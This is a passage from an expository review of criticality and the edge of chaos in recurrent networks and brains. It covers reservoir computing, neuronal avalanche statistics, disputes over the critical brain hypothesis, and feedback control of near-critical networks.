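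Fading memory also makes the network predictable, because someone who knows the weights and the recent inputs can compute the state without measuring it. The number of inputs they need depends on the Lyapunov exponent. A difference in starting states shrinks to 1% in 44 steps at an exponent of −0.105 per step, but takes about 460 steps at −0.01. A network with a longer memory therefore requires a longer record of inputs, which is a direct but fairly mild tradeoff between capability and predictability. In the chaotic regime, the state also depends on where the network started, so even a complete record of inputs isn't enough to compute it.

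In *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004) tested whether computation peaks at the boundary between order and chaos, using units that are either on or off. Each unit receives signals from K others, along with a random stream of high and low inputs from outside. A unit in the wrong state affects K others on average, and each of those changes its output with some probability P. The error therefore spreads to an average of K × P units at the next step. This product is a branching ratio for errors, and it equals 1 at the critical point, where P is 1/K, or 25% when K is 4.

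One task was to determine whether an odd number of three successive past inputs had been high. The network has to remember the inputs and combine them nonlinearly, because a weighted sum cannot give the answer. Performance was highest near the critical line. It fell as the constant part of the input increased, for reasons that Legenstein and Maass call unclear.

In *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein found the same peak in a more general version of the network and for randomly chosen functions of the last five inputs. They also had each unit estimate how likely its output is to change when one of its inputs flips. If the probability is above 1/K, the unit slightly weakens all its incoming weights, and if it is below, the unit slightly strengthens them. Networks that started deep in either regime moved to the boundary, stayed there, and performed as well as networks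 placed there from the start. The rule uses feedback to control a network's distance from criticality, without forecasting the network's activity.

### Telling inputs apart without amplifying noise

A useful reservoir must reach clearly different states for different inputs (separation), but nearly the same state for inputs that differ only by noise, so that the readout generalizes to new examples. These requirements conflict, and strongly ordered networks fail at the first while strongly chaotic ones fail at the second.

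Bertschinger and Natschläger combined the two requirements in one measure. They calculated how far apart two copies of a network end up when their inputs differ, and subtracted the distance that remains when only their starting states differ. Both distances are small in an ordered network and large in a chaotic one, so the difference between them is small in either case, and it peaked at the critical line.

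In *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, Legenstein and Maass (2007) measured separation and generalization individually. They simulated 20 circuits of 540 spiking neurons at each of 90 combinations of connection strength and range.

To measure separation, they fed a circuit 500 different spike patterns, recorded its state after each one, and calculated how many of these states were linearly independent. If all 500 are, a readout can be trained to give any desired answer to each pattern. To measure generalization, they repeated the calculation with 500 noisy copies of four patterns, in which each spike's timing had shifted by around 10 milliseconds. A low number is better in this test, because a high one means the readout can fit random timing differences that will not recur.

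Both numbers rise as the connections get stronger and longer. But large differences between inputs leave lasting traces at most settings, while tiny ones persist only when the circuit is near the edge of chaos or beyond it. The first number therefore exceeds the second by the most in the range where the circuit still tells patterns apart but does not yet amplify the noise. The difference between the two numbers predicted quite well which circuits would best classify noisy patterns, although Legenstein and Maass knew of no theoretical justification for simply subtracting one from the other.

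The location of the edge of chaos depends on the size of the disturbance used to find it. In an earlier study of such circuits, *Methods for Estimating the Computational Power and Generalization Capability of Neural Microcircuits*, Maass, Legenstein and Bertschinger compared inputs that differed for a full second. By that test, the best circuits were well inside the chaotic regime, and they concluded that the edge of chaos was not a reliable predictor of performance. In 2007, Legenstein and Maass instead moved a single spike by half a millisecond and found that the edge ran through the region of best performance. The second test is closer to the definition of a Lyapunov exponent, which concerns very small differences.

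Even with the better test, they considered the edge an unsatisfactory guide, because it is only a line in the space of possible settings, while networks perform well across a broad area around it. The best area also shifts with the task, because tasks differ in what counts as noise. The exact timing of a spike matters if the circuit has to recognize a pattern, but not if it only has to estimate how often a neuron fires.

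### Why there is no single best distance from criticality

*Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues, 2020) tested this task dependence directly on a neuromorphic chip, whose electronic circuits imitate neurons. The network had 32 neurons with 32 connections each. Some connections carried outside input and the rest came from other neurons in the network. A learning rule kept every neuron firing about 20 times a second, so networks with less outside input developed stronger internal connections and moved closer to criticality, with a branching ratio that approached 1 but stayed below it.

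The readout had to output either the number of high values among the last n inputs or whether that number was odd. Counting over five inputs worked best away from criticality, while counting over 25 worked best close to it. The odd-or-even task over 15 inputs also required a near-critical network.

Operating near criticality helps on some tasks and hurts on others because it lengthens a network's memory. Cramer and colleagues could read an input from a single neuron's activity for about 60 milliseconds near criticality, compared with 20 milliseconds further away. The longer memory helps when a task needs old inputs, but otherwise those inputs interfere with new ones.

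Near-critical networks in this experiment also varied more from trial to trial and reacted more strongly to six extra spikes. The setting that gave the best performance on the harder tasks, which required more memory, therefore also made individual runs less repeatable. On the easy tasks, moving away from criticality improved both performance and repeatability.

Cramer and colleagues could also switch the trained network between near-critical and subcritical states by changing the amount of outside input. Moving to the subcritical state took about 50 updates of the connections, and moving back took about 500. All the task results come from a network of 32 neurons. They also simulated larger networks, but only to check that the size of the avalanches grew as expected.

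Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, looked for counterexamples in 100-node reservoirs that used polynomials instead of tanh. Because of the polynomials, the reservoirs' activity grew without bound when they were pushed too far, instead of becoming chaotic. Carroll calls the boundary where this growth begins the edge of stability, but it is unrelated to the edge of stability in training.

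The first test used a reservoir to estimate one variable of Lorenz's three-variable weather model from another. With some parameters, the error was smallest just before the reservoir became unstable, as the usual rule predicts. With others, the error grew as the reservoir approached instability, because disturbances in the reservoir faded too slowly compared with the weather model's dynamics. The reservoir's state was then no longer a smooth function of the weather model's state, so the readout received less reliable information.

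A second reservoir, with a different input, also performed best away from the boundary, even though its state followed the input system more closely as it neared the boundary. Carroll attributes this to a poor match between the signals in the reservoir and the signal the readout had to produce.

Carroll searched random parameters to find cases of both kinds, so the results prove that the rule has exceptions but don't show how common they are. The tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the variety of a reservoir's activity, measured as entropy, peaks near the boundary even when accuracy does not.

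### How input suppresses chaos

The transition to chaos at gain 1 applies to a network without external input. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky showed in 2010 that a rhythmic input can suppress the chaos, and that the strength needed depends on the input's frequency.

We can calculate the effect for the δ = 1 model if every unit receives fresh random input at each step. The formulas are then the same as for a deep network with random biases, with the input variance replacing the bias variance. For an input variance of 0.05, which means a typical input size of 0.22, the critical weight variance was 1.76. This corresponds to a critical gain of 1.33, compared with 1 without input. A network with a gain of 1.22 is chaotic without input, but with this input its exponent is about −0.03, so two copies that start in different states converge.

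Input suppresses chaos partly because it pushes units toward the flat parts of tanh, where they pass on less of any disturbance. In the continuous-time model, the suppression is stronger than this saturation alone would suggest. *Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018) derives the exact condition for chaos under time-varying input and finds that the transition occurs at a significantly higher coupling strength than a local stability calculation predicts. A disturbance can grow briefly without the network being chaotic, because the input keeps changing the network's state and therefore the directions in which disturbances grow.

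An exponent measured without input can therefore be misleading about how a network behaves in use, because a network that is unpredictable without input may still respond reliably to a signal.

### What training does to chaos

Reservoir computing leaves the recurrent connections untrained, partly because training them is difficult when the dynamics are chaotic. Backpropagation in a recurrent network runs back through time steps instead of layers, and the gradient again grows or shrinks exponentially. Over 100 steps, it grows by a factor of about six million at g = 2 and shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size at g = 0.9.

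Mikhaeil and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradients always diverge in chaotic recurrent networks, though they stay bounded in networks that settle into a steady state or a repeating cycle. The result matters most when a network has to imitate a chaotic system, since it must then be chaotic itself. Their remedy, which resembles feedback control, was to reset the network to the true data from time to time during training, at intervals based on how fast the system's errors grow.

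A network that is chaotic before training can still behave reliably afterward. In 2009, Sussillo and Abbott published FORCE learning, which adjusts the weights rapidly to keep the output error small from the start of training. The output also feeds back into the network, where it acts much like the suppressing input described above. Networks that had been spontaneously chaotic learned to produce a wide range of complex patterns, including recorded human walking and running movements.

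Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary gradient training on a much larger scale in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*. They trained 4,800 networks, each with 198 recurrent units, to recognize handwritten digits from 28 rows of pixels shown one at a time. Most of the networks had randomly drawn weights, and the initial gain ranged from 0.5 to 5. They calculated the Lyapunov exponents while the networks were processing images, so the exponents include the effect of input.

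According to the paper's abstract, training moves both stable and chaotic networks closer to the edge of chaos. The detailed results support this better for the stable networks. The exponents of initially chaotic networks changed much less, and one passage reports no decrease in them. Gradient training may therefore bring a stable network close to criticality but leave a strongly chaotic one roughly where it was.

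Accuracy rose with the initial gain and peaked at the transition. Networks that started slightly beyond the transition were still highly accurate and learned faster, but accuracy fell sharply at much higher gains. The chaotic networks also changed their recurrent weights less during training and relied more on the readout, much as a reservoir does.

Mastrovito and colleagues then tested the networks with random noise that was absent from training. Accuracy fell further in the chaotic networks than in the ordered ones. On this task, starting beyond the edge of chaos made networks learn faster but left them more sensitive to noise after training. It did not make them more accurate than networks that started at the edge.

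## Whether brains operate near a critical point

Experimenters can set the connection strengths of an artificial network and calculate how far it is from its critical point. For a brain, they have to infer that distance from the pattern of activity in a small sample of neurons, and most of the dispute over the critical brain hypothesis is about whether that inference is sound.

### Avalanches in slices of rat cortex

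In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published the measurements that started this line of research. They grew slices of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes, spaced 0.2 millimeters apart, and recorded seven of these cultures for at least ten hours each. An electrode counted as active when its voltage dipped sharply, which happens when many nearby neurons fire together. They divided the recordings into time bins of about 4 milliseconds and treated each unbroken run of active bins as one avalanche. An avalanche's size was the number of electrodes that became active, and its duration was the number of bins.

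Avalanche sizes, measured in electrodes, followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so an avalanche ten times as large was about 32 times as rare. Durations followed a power law with an exponent near 2, up to a cutoff.

A branching process at its critical point has the same two exponents. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching ratio directly, by comparing the number of active electrodes in the first two bins of each avalanche. The ratio was 1.04 for avalanches that began at a single electrode and 0.90 for the rest. When they shifted the events randomly by about 4 milliseconds, the estimate fell to 0.7, so the result depended on the precise order in which electrodes became active.

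Drugs can push such cultures away from this state in either direction. In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15 recordings, five per condition. Untreated cultures had power-law avalanches. When a drug weakened excitation, avalanches stayed small and short, and large ones became exponentially rare. When a drug blocked inhibition, an excess of avalanches spread across almost the whole array. Untreated tissue therefore lies somewhere between the subcritical and supercritical regimes, as the hypothesis predicts.

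Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, found that a power law fit avalanche sizes significantly better than an exponential, lognormal or gamma distribution. But the result depends partly on which avalanches researchers include. Dehghani, who has analyzed similar recordings, warns that raising the minimum size can improve the fit by discarding most of the data. Setting the maximum size to the number of electrodes can remove real events, because an avalanche may activate the same electrode twice.

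The width of the time bins also affects the measured avalanches, because wide bins merge separate avalanches and narrow bins split single ones. Beggs and Plenz obtained the exponent of 1.5 by matching the bin width to the average interval between successive events on the array.

### The exponent test

Power laws alone are weak evidence of criticality, so researchers turned to a stricter test based on how avalanche size relates to duration. Kanders and Stoop also used this test on their simulated network. Let τ be the exponent for sizes and α the exponent for durations, and suppose that avalanches of duration D have an average size proportional to D^γ.

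The share of avalanches that last longer than D is then proportional to D^−(α−1), and the share larger than S is proportional to S^−(τ−1). If longer avalanches are also larger, those that last longer than D are roughly the same ones that are larger than D^γ. The two shares must therefore shrink at the same rate, which gives

γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

Researchers measure all three exponents separately and check whether they satisfy the equation. For a critical branching process, τ is 1.5 and α is 2, so γ should be 2, and an avalanche that lasts twice as long should be four times as large.

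Many brain recordings satisfy the equation, but with a different value of γ. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2024) reports that the exponents for size and duration vary between about 1.5 and 3 across recordings, while γ stays between about 1.1 and 1.3. An avalanche that lasts twice as long is therefore only 2.1 to 2.5 times as large. If these brains are near a critical point, it is not the critical point of a simple branching process.

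In 2019, Fontenele, Copelli and colleagues found this common scaling in recordings from awake and anesthetized mammals, isolated reptile brains and cultured slices of rat cortex. They also examined public data from monkeys and turtles, but Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that these data were too limited for the full test. Some mouse data seemed to conflict with the idea that the brain tends to operate near criticality. Copelli suggested that the mice might have slept badly during the experiment.

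### Does the brain regulate its distance from criticality?

In 2019, Ma, Hengen and colleagues tested whether a brain would return to criticality after being disturbed. They recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days. The activity passed the exponent test in both light and darkness. They then blocked the rats' vision in one eye.

The disturbance moved the network away from criticality, and the network returned over about 48 hours. According to WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), an account from Hengen's university, the disruption began more than a day before the firing rates of individual neurons changed. A change in total activity therefore can't explain it. In the team's simulations, the return to criticality depended largely on inhibitory neurons.

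Brains can also move toward criticality much faster. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* describes an experiment on a turtle brain kept alive outside the body with its eye attached. Switching from darkness to a movie triggered an intense burst of activity far from criticality, followed by a steady state close to it. The brain was better at telling stimuli apart in the steady state, but better at detecting them during the burst. As with the reservoirs trained on different tasks, the best distance from criticality depended on what the network had to do.

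Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, argue that development, learning and other processes all regulate the brain toward criticality. Their meta-analysis covers 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024. They conclude that a long-standing controversy results from a simple methodological choice that has no bearing on the underlying dynamics.

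In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Hengen and Shew ask how far a brain is from criticality. Earlier researchers had usually asked whether a brain was critical or not, and Shew thinks the strict answer to that question is always no. Hengen compares closeness to criticality to body temperature, which the body regulates even though it is never at exactly the same value. Shew adds that the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from it.

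Shew also says that criticality is a large volume rather than a point once we count the thousands of parameters that affect a real brain. This is only loosely right, because a boundary in such a space is a surface. Many combinations of parameter values lie on it, but a small change in the wrong direction still crosses it.

Hengen argues that experiments find no criticality when they record animals repeating a well-practiced task. When a rat presses a lever for the 25,000th time, its brain activity has one dominant timescale and doesn't look critical. It looks critical again as soon as the rat walks away. Hengen likens a near-critical brain to an F-16, a fighter jet that can turn quickly because it is close to being uncontrollable, while a stable 747 needs much more force to change direction.

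He also thinks that sleep exists to restore criticality. Recordings of rats over 10 to 14 days are consistent with this: waking experience gradually disrupted criticality, and sleep restored it. In other data that Hengen and Shew analyzed, ferrets whose visual cortex was further from criticality changed less after hours of exposure to the same pattern, and this distance accounted for 99% of the variation between animals. Hengen also described mice that learned to hunt cockroaches in about a fifth of the usual time after his laboratory altered their sleep to bring them closer to criticality. His team had not yet published that result. The quantity measured in these experiments could matter for learning even if researchers disagree about whether to call it distance from criticality.

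The meta-analysis has a different weakness. Adding more datasets reduces chance errors, but it can't correct a test that non-critical systems also pass.

### Systems that pass the tests without being critical

*Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (Destexhe and Touboul, 2021) applied the analysis from the 2019 comparison to two simulated systems known not to be critical. One was a standard model of a cortical network. In the other, neurons fired at random, at a rate that drifted up and down.

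Destexhe and Touboul ran 200 simulations of each model and fitted power laws to avalanches up to various maximum sizes and durations. All 32,000 distributions passed the test for a power law. For many combinations of cutoffs, the exponents also satisfied the equation, so the original method would have classified both models as critical. They attribute this partly to the cutoffs. The 2019 comparison used cutoffs as low as 15 to 25 time bins, which excludes the long avalanches where critical and non-critical systems should differ most. They also find it odd that deeply anesthetized brains and cultured tissue pass a test for a state that supposedly optimizes information processing.

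Beggs replied in 2022 that signs of criticality in a real brain must come from the collective behavior of its neurons, extend over long periods of time and support information processing, according to the summary in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026). Beggs argued that the two counterexamples lack these features. This is a reasonable objection to using them as models of the brain, but it means that the exponents alone are not enough and researchers also need evidence for each feature.

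Morrell and colleagues showed how easily shared inputs can satisfy the exponent test. They simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons that all responded to the same five slowly changing inputs, which a researcher recording the neurons would not see. In one simulation, the exponents were 1.89 for size and 2.11 for duration, which predicts a γ of about 1.24. The measured γ was 1.24, within the usual range for brain recordings. With only one input, the simulation failed the test when the input changed quickly but passed when it changed slowly enough. When the input was very slow, almost any setting that produced avalanches passed without fine-tuning.

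These neurons produce avalanches without triggering one another because the inputs make all of them more or less active at the same time. Beggs's requirement of collective behavior excludes the simplest version of this explanation, and cultured slices have no other brain areas to supply the inputs. But Morrell and colleagues leave open where the inputs come from. If the network containing the recorded neurons is near critical, its own large fluctuations could supply the slow signal that drives them. The exponents alone don't show whether the signal comes from within the network or from outside it.

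Sipling and colleagues make a more basic objection to the exponent test. They argue that the equation holds in any system without a characteristic scale, even one that is not near a critical point. The derivation above supports this, since it uses only the power laws and the link between size and duration.

Another line of evidence comes from maximum entropy models, which describe how often each pattern of active and silent neurons occurs. Researchers choose the least biased distribution that matches the recorded firing rates and correlations, then analyze it as if it described a physical material. They treat a peak in the equivalent of specific heat as a sign of criticality. Simões and colleagues found this peak in their untreated cultures, but it was equally strong in the cultures with blocked inhibition, whose avalanches were clearly supercritical. The method correctly identified most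 subcritical cultures, so it can help rule out subcriticality, but it can't help establish that a network is critical.

### A slightly subcritical cortex

The branching ratio measures the spread of activity more directly, but researchers have to estimate it from a tiny fraction of the neurons. The usual method compares activity in one time bin with activity in the next. If most of the neurons aren't recorded, many of the spikes that a recorded neuron triggers are missed, and activity seems to die out faster than it does. In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) simulated a network with a true branching ratio of 0.9. The usual method gave 0.312 from a sample of 10% of the neurons and 0.047 from a sample of 1%.

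Their solution is to compare activity over several different time gaps. With a gap of k bins, the strength of the relationship is

r_k = b × m^k,

where m is the branching ratio and b depends on how much of the network is missing. In the 10% sample, r_1 is 0.312 and r_2 should be about 0.281. Neither number is close to 0.9, but their ratio is 0.9, because b cancels out.

Wilting and Priesemann applied this method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the visual cortex of anesthetized cats and the hippocampus of rats. For 4-millisecond time bins, the branching ratios ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of about 0.98. For 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, the estimate was 0.984, whereas the usual method gave 0.271. *Dynamics and Potential Significance of Spontaneous Activity in the Habenula*, a study of a small structure deep in the brain, reported 0.986 after converting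 its results to the same bin width.

Whether a branching ratio of 0.98 counts as critical depends partly on the definition. Hengen and Shew would presumably call it near-critical. Wilting and Priesemann consider it a distinct regime, because a 1.6% difference in how strongly neurons excite one another produces visibly different activity across the network. In the cat recordings, avalanche sizes did not follow the power law expected at criticality, but a simulated network with the estimated branching ratio reproduced them well.

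This doesn't have to conflict with the value near 1 that Beggs and Plenz found. Cultured networks fire in bursts separated by long silences, while the living cortex is continuously active. Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) attribute the difference to outside input, which cultures largely lack. If neurons adjust their connections to keep firing rates steady, those with little outside input need stronger connections to one another, as the neurons on the neuromorphic chip did.

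Slow shared inputs could also distort the corrected method's estimates. The method estimates the branching ratio from how long activity takes to fade, and an input that varied over about 200 milliseconds could produce the same pattern as a branching ratio of 0.98. Wilting and Priesemann consider this unlikely because most recordings passed tests for changing inputs, the estimates varied no more over time than in a simulation with constant input, and the cats saw no stimulus. But input could still have come from other brain areas, and the predicted exponential decay fit only 14 of the 21 recordings.

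One possible reason is that a single branching ratio doesn't describe the whole population. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (October 2026) studied thousands of neurons across a large area of the visual cortex of awake mice, using two-photon calcium imaging, in which a laser makes active neurons light up. In *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches*, Bellay, Klaus and colleagues (2015) had already used this technique to find avalanches without a characteristic size in awake rats.

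The definition of an avalanche causes a problem in the larger recordings. If 1,000 neurons each fire once a second, independently, a 4-millisecond bin contains four spikes on average, and fewer than 2% of bins are empty. Unrelated avalanches therefore overlap and appear to be one. Stefens and colleagues separated them by using an algorithm to find recurring patterns across neurons and time.

Stefens and colleagues found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. Avalanches linked to the animal's arousal spread most widely and came from the subnetworks closest to criticality. They also argue that recordings from a small area miss parts of these avalanches and so make the brain look more subcritical than it is. The corrected estimator compensates for missing neurons, but it assumes that the recorded ones represent the rest. If subnetworks differ as much as Stefens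 and colleagues report, an estimate of 0.98 may be an average over some closer to criticality and others further away.

The new result depends heavily on how the algorithm divides up the activity. A recent test by Li and colleagues, described in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026), gives some reason for caution. In a simulated network whose dynamics stayed fixed, the choice of time bins and the step that converts calcium signals into spikes could still heavily distort the scaling exponents. That test concerned a different method of analysis, but the same kinds of processing are common in calcium imaging.

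### A phase instead of a point

Sipling and colleagues accept that brain activity has no characteristic scale but doubt that a critical point is the reason. They propose that activity lacks a characteristic scale throughout a phase, which is a range of conditions under which a system behaves in the same general way, as water is liquid at many temperatures. They call this phase memory-induced long-range order.

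"Memory" here means the record that recent activity leaves in neurons' resources, not the ability to remember. A neuron uses up energy and chemical messengers when it fires, and these take much longer to recover than a spike lasts. Because the remaining resources affect which neurons can fire next, they link activity at distant places and times. Sipling and colleagues had previously shown in simulations that coupling a slow variable to fast ones can produce such long-range correlations without a nearby critical point.

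They illustrate the idea with a model of cortical activity on a square grid, varying the ratio between the timescale of the resources and that of neural activity. Avalanches followed power laws for ratios from about 25 to 82. The model had very little activity below this range, and activity never stopped above it. A brain in the middle of such a phase would need no mechanism to keep it near a precise value.

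This proposal could also explain the rat experiment. Blocking one eye would disturb the slow resources as well as the neural activity, and long-range correlations would return only once the resources had built up a new record. A recovery over many hours therefore doesn't prove that the brain regulates itself toward a critical point.

The wide range of power laws is weaker evidence for a phase than it may seem, because a small recording can make a single critical point look wide. In a branching process with Poisson-distributed successors, the power law for avalanche sizes holds up to a cutoff of about

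1/(m − 1 − ln m).

The cutoff is about 190 units at m = 0.9 and 4,900 at m = 0.98. With an array of 60 electrodes, researchers would have difficulty distinguishing a network at either value from one at a true critical point. To establish a critical phase, they would have to show that, throughout the range, the power laws extend further as they record from larger networks.

The existing drug experiments don't settle whether brains operate near a critical point or in an extended phase, because they compare states that are too far apart. For example, the simulated network that Simões and colleagues used alongside their cultures also has neurons with slowly recovering resources, and it is critical at a single value of the recovery setting. They made the network subcritical and supercritical by dividing and multiplying that value by ten. The phase in Sipling and colleagues' model spans only about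 a factor of three, so steps this large would jump over a phase of that width as easily as over a point.

Sipling and colleagues suggest a more gradual experiment. Researchers would add small doses of 2-deoxyglucose, which slows energy production, to cultured neurons while measuring their activity and how quickly they recycle neurotransmitters. If the culture is near a critical point, large avalanches should quickly become exponentially rare as it moves away from that point. If the culture is instead in a phase where power laws occur throughout, they should persist over a wide range of doses and disappear at the edge of the phase.

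### How far a disturbance would spread

The competing explanations predict similar avalanches in recordings, but different effects from experimentally making one neuron fire an extra spike.

| Explanation | Likely effect of one extra spike | Effect of slightly stronger connections |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly critical | Usually dies out quickly but occasionally spreads through the whole network | Activity can grow without dying out |
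| Slightly subcritical (m = 0.98) | About 50 spikes in total on average, fading over a few hundred milliseconds | A 1% increase roughly doubles the total |
| Subnetworks at different distances | Depends on where the spike occurs | Largest in the subnetworks closest to criticality |
| Shared inputs to unconnected neurons | No further spikes | None, since there are no connections |
| Memory-induced phase | Can influence distant neurons, depending on the resources available | Little change, except near the edge of the phase |

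The subcritical estimates also imply very different sensitivities. A branching ratio of 0.963 gives an average total of 27 spikes, while 0.998 gives 500. Making all connections 1% stronger would raise the ratio of a network at the median to about 0.99, which is still subcritical, but would push a network at the top of the range past the critical point.

If shared inputs explain the avalanches, the brain could be hard to predict without observing those inputs, even if an extra spike has little effect. A small change in the inputs would affect many neurons at once. Recordings of spontaneous activity can't easily distinguish this shared effect from a disturbance that spreads between neurons, but researchers can tell them apart by adding spikes at random times and measuring the response.

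Such an experiment would need many repetitions because avalanche sizes vary widely near criticality. At a branching ratio of 0.98, estimating the mean response to within 10% would take about 4,900 trials, even if researchers could record every neuron and the network had no other activity.

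## Noise, reliability and feedback control near a critical point

When an experimenter adds one spike to a near-critical network, it may trigger two more spikes or two thousand, and there is no way to tell in advance which. Such a network can still be easier to control than one further from criticality, as Finlinson, Shew and colleagues (2019) found in a model in *Control of excitable systems is optimal near criticality*. Uncontrolled activity was noisiest at the critical point, but a simple feedback controller could keep the network's average activity on target over the widest range of targets there.

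### A controller that corrects at every step

A fifth of the neurons in the model are inhibitory, and every neuron is either active or silent at each time step. A neuron's probability of being active at the next step is the sum of the weighted signals it receives from active neurons, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 1 set to 1. The network's activity, S, is the fraction of neurons that are active. On average, each step multiplies S by L, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths. L therefore serves as the branching ratio, and its critical value is 1.

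The controller measures S at every step and adds c × (target − S) to every neuron's total, where c is the control strength. Engineers call this proportional control, because the push is proportional to the error. If all neurons have about the same number of connections, average activity follows

next S = L × S + c × (target − S) = (L − c) × S + c × target.

It settles where the next S equals the present one, and the relative error there is

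(L − 1)/(1 + c − L).

With c = 0.5, the strength that Finlinson and colleagues used in their example, this becomes (L − 1)/(1.5 − L).

| L | Activity with a target of 0.5 | Relative error | Factor by which each step multiplies a deviation, with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.417 | −16.7% | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.481 | −3.8% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.02 | 0.521 | +4.2% | 0.52 |

At L = 0.9, activity would fall by a tenth at every step without input, so the controller has to keep raising it. A proportional controller acts only while there is an error, so activity settles at 0.417, where the controller's input of 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.042 replaces the lost tenth. At L = 1, activity has no tendency to rise or fall on average, so the controller only has to cancel its random wandering.

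Feedback also changes how long chance deviations last, because each step multiplies them by L − c instead of L. At L = 0.98, a deviation takes about 50 steps to fall to 37% of its size without control, but with control it more than halves at every step. If each step adds the same amount of noise in both cases, control reduces the variance of the activity about 19-fold. The network and controller together are therefore far from critical, although the connections between the neurons have not changed.

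Finlinson and colleagues suggest that a brain could control its own noise in this way and keep the other benefits of criticality. But the controller also suppresses responses to real signals. At L = 0.98, a small, lasting input raises average activity by 50 times its size without control and by only about twice its size with control. Any remaining benefit would have to come from patterns of activity that leave the average unchanged.

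### What the controller can't do

The zero error at L = 1 is an average over time. The controller makes this one statistic predictable, but activity still varies from step to step, and nobody can predict which neurons will be active next.

The advantage of criticality also depends on the type of controller. Engineers often remove a steady error by adding a second correction proportional to the sum of all past errors. This correction keeps growing until the error is gone. Such a controller could also reach the target at L = 0.9, as long as the neurons could still respond to stronger input.

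Uneven connectivity reduces the range of targets that the proportional controller can reach accurately. A neuron with twice the average number of inputs is certain to fire once half the network is active, so further input has no effect on it. The network then amplifies its activity less than L indicates. At L = 1, the error stays near zero only for targets below the average number of inputs per neuron divided by the largest number of inputs to any neuron. For one of the simulated networks, whose neurons had between 100 and 200 inputs, this limit is 0.75. If the best-connected neurons had ten times the average, it would be 0.1. In networks with a few very well-connected neurons, the error was smallest at a value of L slightly different from 1.

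Unevenness also lowers the maximum strength the control can have before it overcorrects. At L = 1, Finlinson and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 2 for a perfectly even network and about 1.6 for the most uneven type they simulated.

The controller must also act on recent measurements. With c = 0.5 and L = 1, activity still settles if each measurement is two steps old, but if it is three steps old, the controller keeps responding to errors that have already changed sign, and activity swings more and more widely.

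Controllability is a more demanding goal than holding an average steady. Tang and Bassett (2018), in *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks*, define it as the possibility of driving a system from its current state to a specific target state with an outside input. In a linear network, where effects add up, researchers can check this from the connections alone.

In *Applications of optimal nonlinear control to a whole-brain network of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators* (2021), Chouzouris, Roth and colleagues tested whether such calculations carry over to a nonlinear model of 94 brain regions. They computed the most efficient inputs for several tasks. The linear measures matched the results for switching the model from low activity to oscillation, but not for other tasks. The most important regions varied with the task and the model's current state. The result for average activity is therefore weak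 evidence about how hard it would be to put a near-critical brain into a particular pattern.

### Feedback compared with a one-off intervention

Near criticality, feedback has a large advantage over an intervention planned in advance and not adjusted. Suppose an engineer wants to hold activity at 0.5 with a constant input and believes that L is 0.98. Activity settles at the input divided by 1 − L, so the engineer chooses an input of 0.01. If L is really 0.99, activity rises until every neuron is active. The feedback controller doesn't require the value of L, and it holds activity at 0.481 when L is 0.98 and at 0.490 when L is 0.99.

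At L = 1, a single push shifts average activity permanently, but chance deviations also accumulate. After n steps they are typically √n times as large as the noise from one step, so after 100 steps they are typically as large as a push ten times the one-step noise. Under feedback with c = 0.5, the typical deviation stays at about 1.15 times the one-step noise for as long as the controller runs.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

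Feedback can also control systems in which errors grow exponentially. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published the best-known method in 1990. A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to states and cycles that it would stay in forever if it reached them exactly, but they are unstable, so it soon moves away again. Their controller waits until the system is close to one of them, then slightly changes a parameter so that the next step lands almost exactly on it.

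The rule next x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x) shows how small these changes can be. It is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.5 per step, so measuring x a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 14 steps. If x is exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, it stays there, but each step multiplies a small deviation from that value by −1.9. Raising the parameter 3.9 by a small amount raises the next x by 0.19 times that amount, so the controller can cancel a deviation by changing the parameter by ten times the deviation.

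If the controller may change the parameter by at most 0.05, it has to wait until x comes within 0.005 of the chosen value, which typically takes on the order of 100 steps. One adjustment then reduces a deviation of 0.005 to about 0.0002, and later adjustments can be tiny. The controller then keeps x near the chosen value, even though an ordinary measurement would not be enough to forecast the uncontrolled system 100 steps ahead.

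A burst of noise can push x out of the narrow range where the method works, and the controller then has to wait for x to return. Errors in this example also grow in only one direction, unlike in a large chaotic network. Being close to the edge of chaos makes control easier because it allows more time between corrections.

### Does the same stimulus produce the same response?

A controller can correct an error over several attempts, but a sensory signal may arrive only once, whatever state the network is in. If small differences in that state change the response, the signal may be hard to decode from it.

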